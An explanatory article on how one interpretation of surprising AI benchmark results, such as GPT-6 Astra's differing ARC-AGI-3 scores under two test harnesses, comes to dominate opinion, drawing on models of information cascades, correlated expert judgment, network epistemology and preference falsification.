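# How one interpretation of surprising AI results comes to dominate expert and public opinion

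## What it means for one reading of an AI result to dominate

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish test scores with each new model, and outside groups publish their own. Some results are surprising, such as when a model solves problems that earlier models could hardly begin or fails at something most people find easy. Researchers, journalists and investors then have to decide what the result means, and they usually have several explanations to choose from. The model may reason better than earlier ones, its training data may have included similar problems, or the testers may have given it unusual help. Within days or years, one explanation often becomes the accepted one, sometimes because the evidence has settled the matter and sometimes because people have followed a prominent researcher or one another. It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened.

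A *capability result* is a published score, demonstration or claim about what an AI system can do. A *reading* is what someone takes such a result to show about the system, or about AI progress in general. For example, the 62.7% that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored on a set of puzzle games is a capability result. One reading of it is that Astra can work out unfamiliar problems as well as people do, and another is that Astra has had a great deal of practice at puzzle games. A reading is *dominant* in a group when most members state it or take it for granted in public, whatever they think in private. A reading that is dominant among investors may be held by few of the people who design tests, and a dominant reading may be true.

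*Deference* means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the grounds for it oneself. Nobody who follows AI can avoid it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that built the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that each test run of Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000. At that price, even most readers with the skill to repeat the test will not. Deference becomes a problem when the people ultimately being relied on have not checked either.

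### What a score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that reflects its designers' decisions. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions. The model has to find out what the controls do, infer the goal and reach it. At launch, the best model scored 0.37% and people had solved every game, but these two results are not on the same scale. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human moves ÷ model moves)², capped at 1, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as the person gets 1% rather than 10%. Two very different systems could therefore both score 63%, one by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the person, and the other by matching the person on levels carrying 63% of the weight and failing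 the rest.

The human side of the ratio is no more certain. The Decoder described the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September post describes it as the median among those who completed the level, which is easier to match. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put people reliably above 90%. A model that scores 62.7% beats the average person by OpenAI's estimate but is far below human performance by Alberto's. The forum contributor momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, called the launch contrast between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked a scoring rule that guaranteed it.

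Earlier exposure to the test raises a separate doubt. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version of the benchmark in December 2024, ARC Prize disclosed in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. This broke no rule, because those tasks exist to teach the format. But ARC Prize had not yet tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. Withholding tasks only partly solves the problem. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the unpublished "semi-private" tasks in the second version of the benchmark have passed through commercial companies' interfaces and carry some risk of leakage.

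A company can also train a model on the type of puzzle a benchmark uses without showing it any test items. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* contrasted this with results from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 only tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its own predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his benchmark cannot identify what Anthropic used, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

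OpenAI ran a check of this sort on its own model. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and 39.0% on an internal version restricted to flaws from June to August 2026. Such a drop would occur if Astra remembered published flaws, but also if the newer set of flaws were harder.

A result can also depend on the *harness*, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how two models had scored below 1%. OpenAI later did a similar analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, and traced much of the trouble to the test set-up. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each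 time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The earlier score therefore partly reflected limits the testers had placed on the model's memory, which an observer could have mistaken for a failure to learn.

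A high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability when people built the harness for that particular task. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-built its harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the first score came from the people who built the harness. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, made a similar distinction in July when he responded to OpenAI's results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and accepted general settings that any paying developer can use. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

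Prompting and reasoning level matter less, but they can decide a ranking. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI ran Astra with an added message asking for clean code and few new test files. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version, within 0.2 points of two Claude models, and a message like that could plausibly create or erase so small a gap. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reported that OpenAI had changed Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

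### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, and ARC Prize published its own results for the model on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had run Astra in two harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
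| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to carry forward in its visible notes. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra these are retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that had tripled Sol's score in July. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well one model does with the features its maker intended. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to acquire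 any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and holds that a future AGI should manage the games in the Standard harness. A score of 62.7% falls well short of that criterion.

Each headline figure is the best score from six settings. Reporting the best score makes little difference in the adapter column, where all six scores fall within three points, but it matters more in the Standard column, where the worst setting scored 17.5%. Astra also did better in that column with no reasoning effort than with a little. Lack of memory seems to have been the main limit on its performance. With memory, Astra needed almost no extra reasoning.

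OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. Its table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not target the benchmark. The footnote did not include the 62.7% figure. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at that day's news conference. He suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model."

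ARC Prize agreed with much of OpenAI's view but did not go as far as Brockman. It called Astra a step change. In the adapter harness, the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the staff admitted that this had refuted their expectation that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. They also wrote that they were "not claiming that it is AGI". They had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, said that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

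ARC Prize's page showed both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the first day: 62.7%, and 99.9% with a custom adapter. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower score on 3 September. The programmer and blogger Willison led with 99.9% and gave the lower score in the same sentence. But the comparison that spread was 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, two scores from different harnesses. Three days later, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledged that it had printed that comparison without mentioning the difference. Its earlier article, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, had treated the result as third-party verification of human parity, based on a remark by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, that OpenAI had included in its launch post. The remark was accurate for the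 adapter harness but did not name it.

Other critics questioned OpenAI's handling of numbers in general. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed after publication, some more than once. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told her that this might be "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better figure. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found such late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to state what had changed. For the ARC-AGI-3 score, an innocent explanation seems adequate. The draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum effort, and 99.9% is the best score at any effort, which is what OpenAI's post says it reports. Using the best score at any effort raises the result by 1.3 points, much less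 than the difference of more than 30 points that comes from the choice of harness.

Live Science described the adapter as a proprietary layer that rivals cannot use. The Next Web noted that it relies on documented features open to any developer, which fits Chollet's account in July, so the complaint about secrecy is weak. The complaint about the comparison is stronger. OpenAI's own staff had shown five weeks earlier that the same two features lifted Sol far above its official score, yet the launch table listed Sol's score without them.

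The Next Web's headline exaggerates in the other direction. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. Those scores come from different sets of games, but Astra also did far better when both models played the semi-private set in the official harness, scoring 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. It is much less clear how far this gain extends beyond puzzle games. On an index that combines many tests, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra about level with Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own table lists the scores as 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

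The 99.9% figure spread much more easily than Brockman's interpretation of it, which met with scepticism at both The Next Web and Live Science. By late November, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The launch graphs that the newsletter writer thezvi lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* do not include ARC-AGI-3, and the users quoted there argued mainly about the model's poor grasp of what they wanted.

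### Two routes to agreement

Suppose that in a few years nearly everyone in the field agrees that Astra could learn new tasks as well as a person. They might have examined evidence separately and reached the same conclusion, which is *evidence-driven convergence*, or followed one another's stated views, which is *socially driven convergence*. In the purest form of the latter, the information cascade, each person sensibly follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Real episodes mix the two, and the mix matters to anyone who treats the agreement as a reason for belief, because the agreement of a thousand people who followed one careful tester is no more reliable than that tester's judgment.

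The philosopher Alvin Goldman put this exactly in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who faces two disagreeing experts, cannot judge their arguments, and wonders whether to side with the one who has more supporters. Say that expert X has endorsed a claim, and that Y now endorses it as well. Y's endorsement should move the novice only by this ratio:

P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y endorses, given that X does and the claim is false)

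If Y would repeat whatever X says, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. In his view, Y's agreement adds evidence if Y would have been somewhat less likely to agree had X been wrong, even if Y is not completely independent of X.

Endorsements from five experts can justify near-certainty or only a little more confidence than one endorsement would, depending on how independently the experts judged. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false, and a novice starts at even odds. One endorsement makes the odds 4 to 1. If all five experts judged separately, their endorsements make the odds 1,024 to 1. If four of them only repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If those four each check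 a little, enough that each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.2, the odds rise to about 8 to 1.

David Coady argued in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle does not hold in general. Someone who copies an expert wholesale may have chosen that expert carefully, and the choice is then evidence about the expert. That seems right, and it gives some weight to the followers of people with good records. But followers who all chose their expert for the same reason, such as fame, do not each add separate evidence. In the Astra case, the many reports of 99.9% rest on at most two sets of measurements, ARC Prize's and OpenAI's.

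Goldman's rule concerns one more voice, while Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) considers a whole community. Researchers may agree because they share a bias or a common opponent, so Miller proposed that outsiders should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. He named three conditions that make this likely. The first is social calibration, which means that the parties use their terms in the same sense and share basic standards of evidence. Without it, their agreement may be only verbal. The second is apparent consilience, where several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, so a lucky error in one of them is a poor explanation of the agreement. The third is social diversity. If the people who agree differ in background, employer and interest, a shared interest is unlikely to have produced the agreement.

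Brockman's reading does poorly on the first two of Miller's conditions. He and ARC Prize did not apply the term AGI in the same way, and the puzzle games and the Artificial Analysis index supported different conclusions. The narrower reading, that Astra learns unfamiliar games far better than any model before it, does better because OpenAI and an outside foundation with its own reputation at stake both accept it. Miller's conditions are hard for a layperson to apply, since they require judging whether two tests really are different kinds of evidence. As he intended, they can show at best that a reading is probable.

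### Five observable tests

Nobody can directly observe a community forming an opinion, but each route to agreement tends to leave evidence. Because people may accept a true reading out of deference, or a false one even after several honest checks, the tests below mainly show how agreement arose. Only the last directly tests whether the reading is right.

1. Did people check separately? The number to count is separate runs, reanalyses and new tests, rather than endorsements. Ning's private puzzle games count as a separate check on Opus 5, while an article that repeats a launch table does not.

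2. Did opinion move when evidence arrived, or when a prominent person spoke? Dates can often show which came first. The test fails when both arrive together, as they did when OpenAI printed Kamradt's praise beside Astra's scores.

3. Do private and public views match? Anonymous surveys can reveal a difference, and so can people who have left an organisation. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model; Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged", as Forlini recalled. People can also misjudge what their colleagues believe, which keeps a public view in place after private support has gone.

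4. Does contrary evidence change the view? ARC Prize gave up its expectation about human efficiency within the post that reported the refuting data, and The Next Web corrected its own comparison within three days. A group that explains away each new result, or never mentions it, is probably holding its reading in place by other means.

5. Does the reading predict later results? In July Alberto observed, with some irony about people who extend lines on charts, that the trend implied saturation of ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. It took less than two months in the adapter harness and has not happened with Astra in the Standard one. The rival readings of Opus 5 can face the same trial: if practice on similar games explains its 30.2%, models trained in that way should keep stumbling when a new game combines its rules in an unfamiliar manner, and if better reasoning explains it, they should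 stop.

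## Models of how a group settles on one opinion

A wrong interpretation can come to dominate a group even when everyone in it is honest, careful and free to disagree. Economists showed this in two separate 1992 papers about people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Later models drop some of those papers' assumptions, so that people may share their evidence, hide their real views or all consult the same AI system. Each change affects how much the group's agreement counts as evidence.

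### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined a queue of people who each decide once whether to adopt something of unknown value. Their set-up applies to a new AI result with little change. Suppose an AI model has made a large gain on a benchmark, and one interpretation is that it reasons better. This interpretation is as likely to be true as false. Each person has checked it privately, perhaps by trying the model on a few problems, and each check independently has a 70% chance of being right. One after another, they publicly endorse or reject the interpretation. Each person knows what the people ahead chose but not what they found, and wants only to be right.

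The first person has only her own check, so she follows it. The second can work out from her choice what she found. If his check agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two checks cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose both endorse the reading. The third person knows that the first endorsement reflects a favourable check and that the second probably does too. Together they outweigh one unfavourable check, so she endorses the reading whatever she found herself. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, so they all endorse the reading too, which is called an information cascade. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

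The probabilities follow from the first two checks. If the reading is true and each check is right with probability p, then after two people:

- both have endorsed it, which starts a correct cascade, with probability p(p + 1)/2 = 0.595;
- both have rejected it, which starts a wrong cascade, with probability (2 − p)(1 − p)/2 = 0.195;
- they have split, so that no cascade has started, with probability p(1 − p) = 0.21.

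Each further pair of people starts a cascade in 79% of the groups that are still undecided, so after ten people only about one group in 2,400 is undecided. In the long run, 0.595/0.79, or about 75%, of groups settle on the right opinion and 25% on the wrong one. A group of any size is only five percentage points more reliable than one member. If 101 people made the same checks and voted by secret ballot, the majority would be wrong about 13 times in a million. Even three people voting secretly would be right 78% of the time, more often than the cascade.

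Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion and gave an extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on general opinion and picks A. Everyone else reasons the same way and picks A, although their pooled information would make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own information, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee called this harm to others the herd externality. He concluded that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's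 choices.

How often a group goes wrong depends heavily on small details. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), a paper about groups that rank several options, has people settle a tie by following their own signal instead of flipping a coin, so the second person's choice always reveals her signal. When signals are right 70% of the time, this change raises the share of groups that lock in correctly from 75% to 84%.

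A group can be right more often when its first speaker is slightly less accurate than the others rather than slightly more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the first person is known to be slightly more accurate, the second person defers to her, and so does everyone else. If she is known to be slightly less accurate, the second person relies on his own check, and later people learn from it. If everyone else's checks are right 70% of the time, a first speaker who is right 71% of the time leaves the whole group right 71% of the time, while one who is right 69% of the time leaves it right about 80% of the time.

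| How the group decides | Chance that it ends up right |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% |
| Queue behind a first speaker who is right 71% of the time | 71% |
| Queue, with a coin flip to settle ties | 75% |
| Secret vote of three | 78% |
| Queue behind a first speaker who is right 69% of the time | 80% |
| Queue, with ties settled by one's own check | 84% |
| Secret vote of eleven | 92% |
| Secret vote of 101 | 99.999% |

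Following a prominent researcher who is slightly better informed is sensible for each follower, but the group loses everything the followers knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it plausible that the best-informed person would usually speak first, because that person gains the least from waiting for others.

### Why cascades are fragile

An outsider who sees two people endorse the reading should put the odds that it is true at about 3 to 1 (0.595 to 0.195). After a thousand endorsements the odds are still 3 to 1, because the other 998 people ignored their own checks. A small amount of new public evidence can therefore end the cascade. For example, someone might publish a test that goes against the reading but is right only 57% of the time, which makes it weaker evidence than any one person's own check. If the next person's own check was also unfavourable, she now has good reason to reject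 the reading. Because her choice depends on what she found, later people can learn from it, and the group starts to gather evidence again.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted this with other causes of conformity, which usually grow stronger as more people join in: punishment of dissenters, practical advantages in making the same choice as others, and a preference for agreement. The difference gives a rough test of why an interpretation is popular. If it collapses after one modest contrary result, few people had much evidence for it. An interpretation that survives several such results has some other support, which may be social pressure or good evidence.

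Repeated public evidence makes wrong cascades rarer. In one worked example, 1,000 people have checks that are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of groups end in the correct cascade. With an average of one public release, the share rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%. AI research often has releases of this kind, because outside groups rerun tests and researchers can check old explanations against new models. However, the calculation assumes that releases are independent, and reruns of the same benchmark are not.

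Evidence released after a cascade has begun helps everyone, but a weak public signal released before the first person decides can leave some people worse off, because the first choices then reveal less about what those people found in their own private checks. A company's launch post comes at this early point, since most outsiders read the company's interpretation of a result before they have tried the model.

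Several of the model's assumptions fit AI research poorly. Researchers return to a question, change their minds and give reasons, whereas people in the model decide once, in a fixed order. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared their model with a version in which people see all earlier signals instead of only the choices. In that version, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what people do. Published code and logs, such as ARC Prize's gameplay records, bring a field closer to this second version.

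Researchers can also say how likely they think an interpretation is, rather than only accept or reject it. Someone who puts it at 60% reveals more than someone who just endorses it. Bikhchandani and colleagues, citing a 1991 result by the economist In Ho Lee, noted that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range of actions.

The model fits better where people see only other people's conclusions. An editor who sees three rivals run the same headline, or an investor who hears that several laboratories accept a claim, knows roughly as much as the third person in the model. Researchers have also produced cascades in experiments, where they can enforce the model's rules.

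### How many independent opinions a group holds

The queue begins with independent checks, but people who follow AI often begin with related ones. They read the same launch post and try the model on the same public tasks. Suppose that n people each estimate some quantity, such as the score a model would have reached without practice on similar puzzles. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The error in the group's average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

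m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people and r = 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding another 900 people with the same correlation would raise m by less than 0.1, because m cannot exceed 1/r. If r fell to 0.1, m for the original 100 people would be about 9. Consulting a few people who use different methods and sources is therefore a better way to find out whether a reading is right than consulting many similar people.

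As a field grows, its members may also become more alike. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that when scientists share data, methods and collaborators, they understand and trust one another's work more, but genuine replication becomes less likely, so they grow more certain on weaker grounds. Under the formula, 20 researchers whose opinions have a correlation of 0.15 are equivalent to about 5.2 independent opinions. If the field grows to 100 researchers and closer contact doubles the correlation, they are equivalent to about 3.3.

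The formula is easy to misuse because r measures correlation between errors, not opinions. Two excellent judges will often agree because both are close to the truth, and that agreement is no reason to discount either. Measuring r requires a record of past questions with known answers. Such records exist for some forecasts, but nobody has one for questions such as whether a model "really reasons". Correlated errors also lead to double counting in estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. The formula also gives everyone equal weight. Richardson, Davis and Keil point out in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* that deferring to the first few speakers can make a group more accurate if only those speakers have relevant expertise.

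### When good communication ends a search too early

In the cascade model, people keep their evidence private. A model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1998) shows that a group may settle on the wrong option even when its members share all their evidence. In their model, people produce new evidence only about the option they are using, so a group that abandons an option stops learning about it.

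In 2007 the philosopher Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied the model to science, starting with an example of four medical researchers. Doctors know the old treatment well, and further work on it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers' initial probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment looks better, so only the last two try the new one. It is in fact better, but both experiments come out slightly against it, each with a result that had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse. After the four share these results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, so they stop testing the new one and never learn that it is better.

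There is a 16% chance that both results are unlucky. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run a second experiment, which might have corrected the error. Everyone in the example reasons properly and shares evidence fully, but the harm arises because the same unlucky results reach everyone at once.

Zollman then simulated groups with different patterns of communication, running each 10,000 times. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, each is also linked to a central figure. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle found the better option most often and groups in a complete network least often, but those in a complete network settled much faster. Bala and Goyal had found something similar for an endless line of people, who always converge on the right answer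 unless the line includes a "royal family" whom everyone can see. The bad luck of these few people can then mislead the whole population. Zollman's simulations suggest that prominence is not the main cause of such errors, since the complete network has no central figure and did worse than the wheel.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far Zollman's result depends on his choice of numbers. Zollman had compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, in groups of at most ten. The 2017 paper varied the better option's success rate, the number of trials per round and the size of the group. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also had little to gain from having fewer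 connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network converged on the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle did so 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only where learning is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round yields little data. Even there, they preferred having some researchers stubbornly keep exploring an unpopular option, or requiring more data before settling a question. Both protect the group without slowing everyone down. They also cited two variants of the model in which dense communication does better, one with researchers who often explore at random and one with biased members who try to sway the rest. In all the versions that they discussed, however, some temporary diversity of opinion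 helped.

Any network of researchers is likely to notice a gain as large as GPT-6 Astra's in the Standard harness. It is harder to tell whether practice on similar puzzles explains part of a gain, because the differences are small and few people can afford to test it. Zollman's effect appears under these conditions.

Some of the model's features fit less well. The researchers in Zollman's model know exactly how good the old option is and which few values the new one could have. They also learn nothing about an option that nobody is using, whereas an abandoned AI method may gain support from work on faster chips or larger datasets. Most importantly, the model is about what researchers choose to work on, so it applies to an interpretation of a result only if that interpretation stops people from running further tests. For example, if everyone decides that leaked answers explain a high score,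 they may not build a new version of the test.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community in which researchers copy each other more carefully. Each researcher adopts the whole strategy of the most successful neighbour, but only if it improves on the researcher's own results. Because this copying includes a test, it is closer to how engineers adopt a training method than to how people adopt an opinion about one.

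### When public and private views differ

The people in these models never care about agreement itself, though some real researchers do. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) changes a network model of this kind so that people prefer to act as their neighbours do. Conformity generally makes an accurate consensus harder to reach. A researcher who privately favours a different option but goes along with their neighbours stops producing evidence about that option. The results depend on who is connected to whom, and the simulated communities sometimes split permanently into camps.

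The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for misstating one's views under social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people deciding what to say publicly weigh the outcome of the debate, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One person can rarely change the outcome, so the choice is mostly between protecting their reputation and saying what they think. People differ in how many others must openly agree with them before they will speak.

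Small differences in how many others people need to hear before they speak can have large effects. Imagine ten researchers who all privately doubt a popular interpretation. One will speak alone, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven each need a different number of others, from three to nine. Only the first person speaks, and an observer would conclude that 90% of the group accept the interpretation. Suppose one of the two who needed two others now needs only one. She joins the first speaker, which is enough for the person who still needs two, and so on until all ten have spoken, though nobody's private opinion has changed. Pluralistic ignorance, in which most people doubt a view but think others accept it, can therefore last a long time and then end suddenly.

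A false public stance can also start an ordinary cascade. Richardson and colleagues built a computational model in which people vote in turn, each weighing their private belief against the wish to please others. This wish does not directly change what anyone believes, but it can mislead later voters. Suppose Jill votes first and Jack agrees with her to win her favour. If Alice votes third and does not know Jack's motive, she will count his vote as a second piece of evidence and may sensibly abandon her own view. People who do not care about Jill's approval then follow Alice. By the end, most of the group may sincerely hold an opinion that rests on Jill's evidence and a vote Jack cast to please her.

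Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined these processes in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely or important something is by how easily they can recall examples. In an *availability cascade*, each public mention of a claim makes it easier to recall, and so makes it seem more plausible. Some people then repeat the claim because they believe it, and others because doubting it would make them look ignorant or uncaring. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists or organisations that understand this process and try to start it. They were writing about public fear of environmental and health risks, but striking AI scores can spread in the same way, as the mismatched comparison between Astra and its predecessor did.

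A public statement can change behaviour even when it contains no new information about the subject. Suppose each of the ten researchers learns from a private message that all ten have doubts. None knows whether the others received the message, so a cautious person may still stay silent. If someone instead reads the message aloud at a meeting, everyone knows that everyone has heard it. The doubts have become *common knowledge*, and the risk of speaking alone disappears.

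The same process can strengthen a dominant interpretation. When a company announces a breakthrough at a widely watched event, each investor knows that other investors have heard the claim and may act on it. An investor who privately doubts the claim may still buy shares, because the price depends on what the others do.

These accounts assume that people lose something by disagreeing. That is plausible for an employee who doubts the employer's claims, and it fits the timing of Yann LeCun's criticism of Meta. It is less plausible for independent critics of AI, who can gain readers by opposing a popular view. Availability cascades probably describe the general public better than specialists, who can look up the scores. Few statements become common knowledge across the whole field, because researchers, investors and newspaper readers follow different sources.

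### Many people consulting one AI system

People increasingly ask AI systems what to make of the news, including news about AI. If many of them consult the same system, they adopt the same errors. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to the cascade model. Each social media user in the model has a private impression of a news story and sees one AI verdict on whether the story is true, along with the judgments of earlier users.

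The outcome depends on whether the AI verdict is at least as accurate as one person's own impression, a comparison called the Gateway. If it is, the first user follows the verdict whatever her own impression. The second user therefore can't infer that impression from her judgment and is in the same position she was, so everyone repeats the AI verdict. Suppose that private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI system 85%. The AI verdict then provides about as much evidence as two private impressions that agree, and the crowd is right 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, everyone repeats the wrong verdict, however many users there are.

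If the system is less accurate than individual users, early users still act on their own impressions. If those impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd ends up right 89% of the time when the AI verdict is correct and 62% of the time when it is wrong. In this model, the crowd does better by following the AI from the start only if the system is right more than 84.5% of the time. A system that is right 71% of the time harms the group in the same way as the slightly better first speaker in the original queue, because everyone defers to it and the group is right only 71% of the time.

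Outsiders can easily overestimate how much such agreement proves. Someone who sees a thousand matching judgments should still be only 85% confident, because the only evidence is the single AI verdict.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment on news stories, with 480 sequences of 11 people. The AI system was right 75% of the time, while people's first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. Fully rational users who knew these figures would have followed the system every time, but the real users did not. When they saw the AI verdict after forming an impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression on average, but as much weight as about 3.5 judgments by other users. When they saw it first, they gave it as much weight as about six such judgments. Most never followed the AI verdict on its strength alone, while a minority were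 ready to do so at once. These users would have done better to defer more, because independence has little value when private evidence is poor.

In the simulations, relying too much on a weak system did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. Giving different users independent AI verdicts helped keep their evidence in circulation. The model requires one fixed verdict that everyone sees unchanged. In practice, people use several chatbots and phrase their questions differently, so the answers they get vary. But if the chatbots all draw on the same launch post, their answers may contain the same errors, and using several would provide less independence than it seems to.

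An AI system may also learn from opinions that it has helped to form. In the model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, each person starts with one independent piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's current beliefs and publishes a summary, which people mix into their own views. The system's output changes in each period by this rule:

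new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

A low ρ means the system updates quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues compared the group's eventual consensus with the plain average of all the initial evidence, which is the best the group could do.

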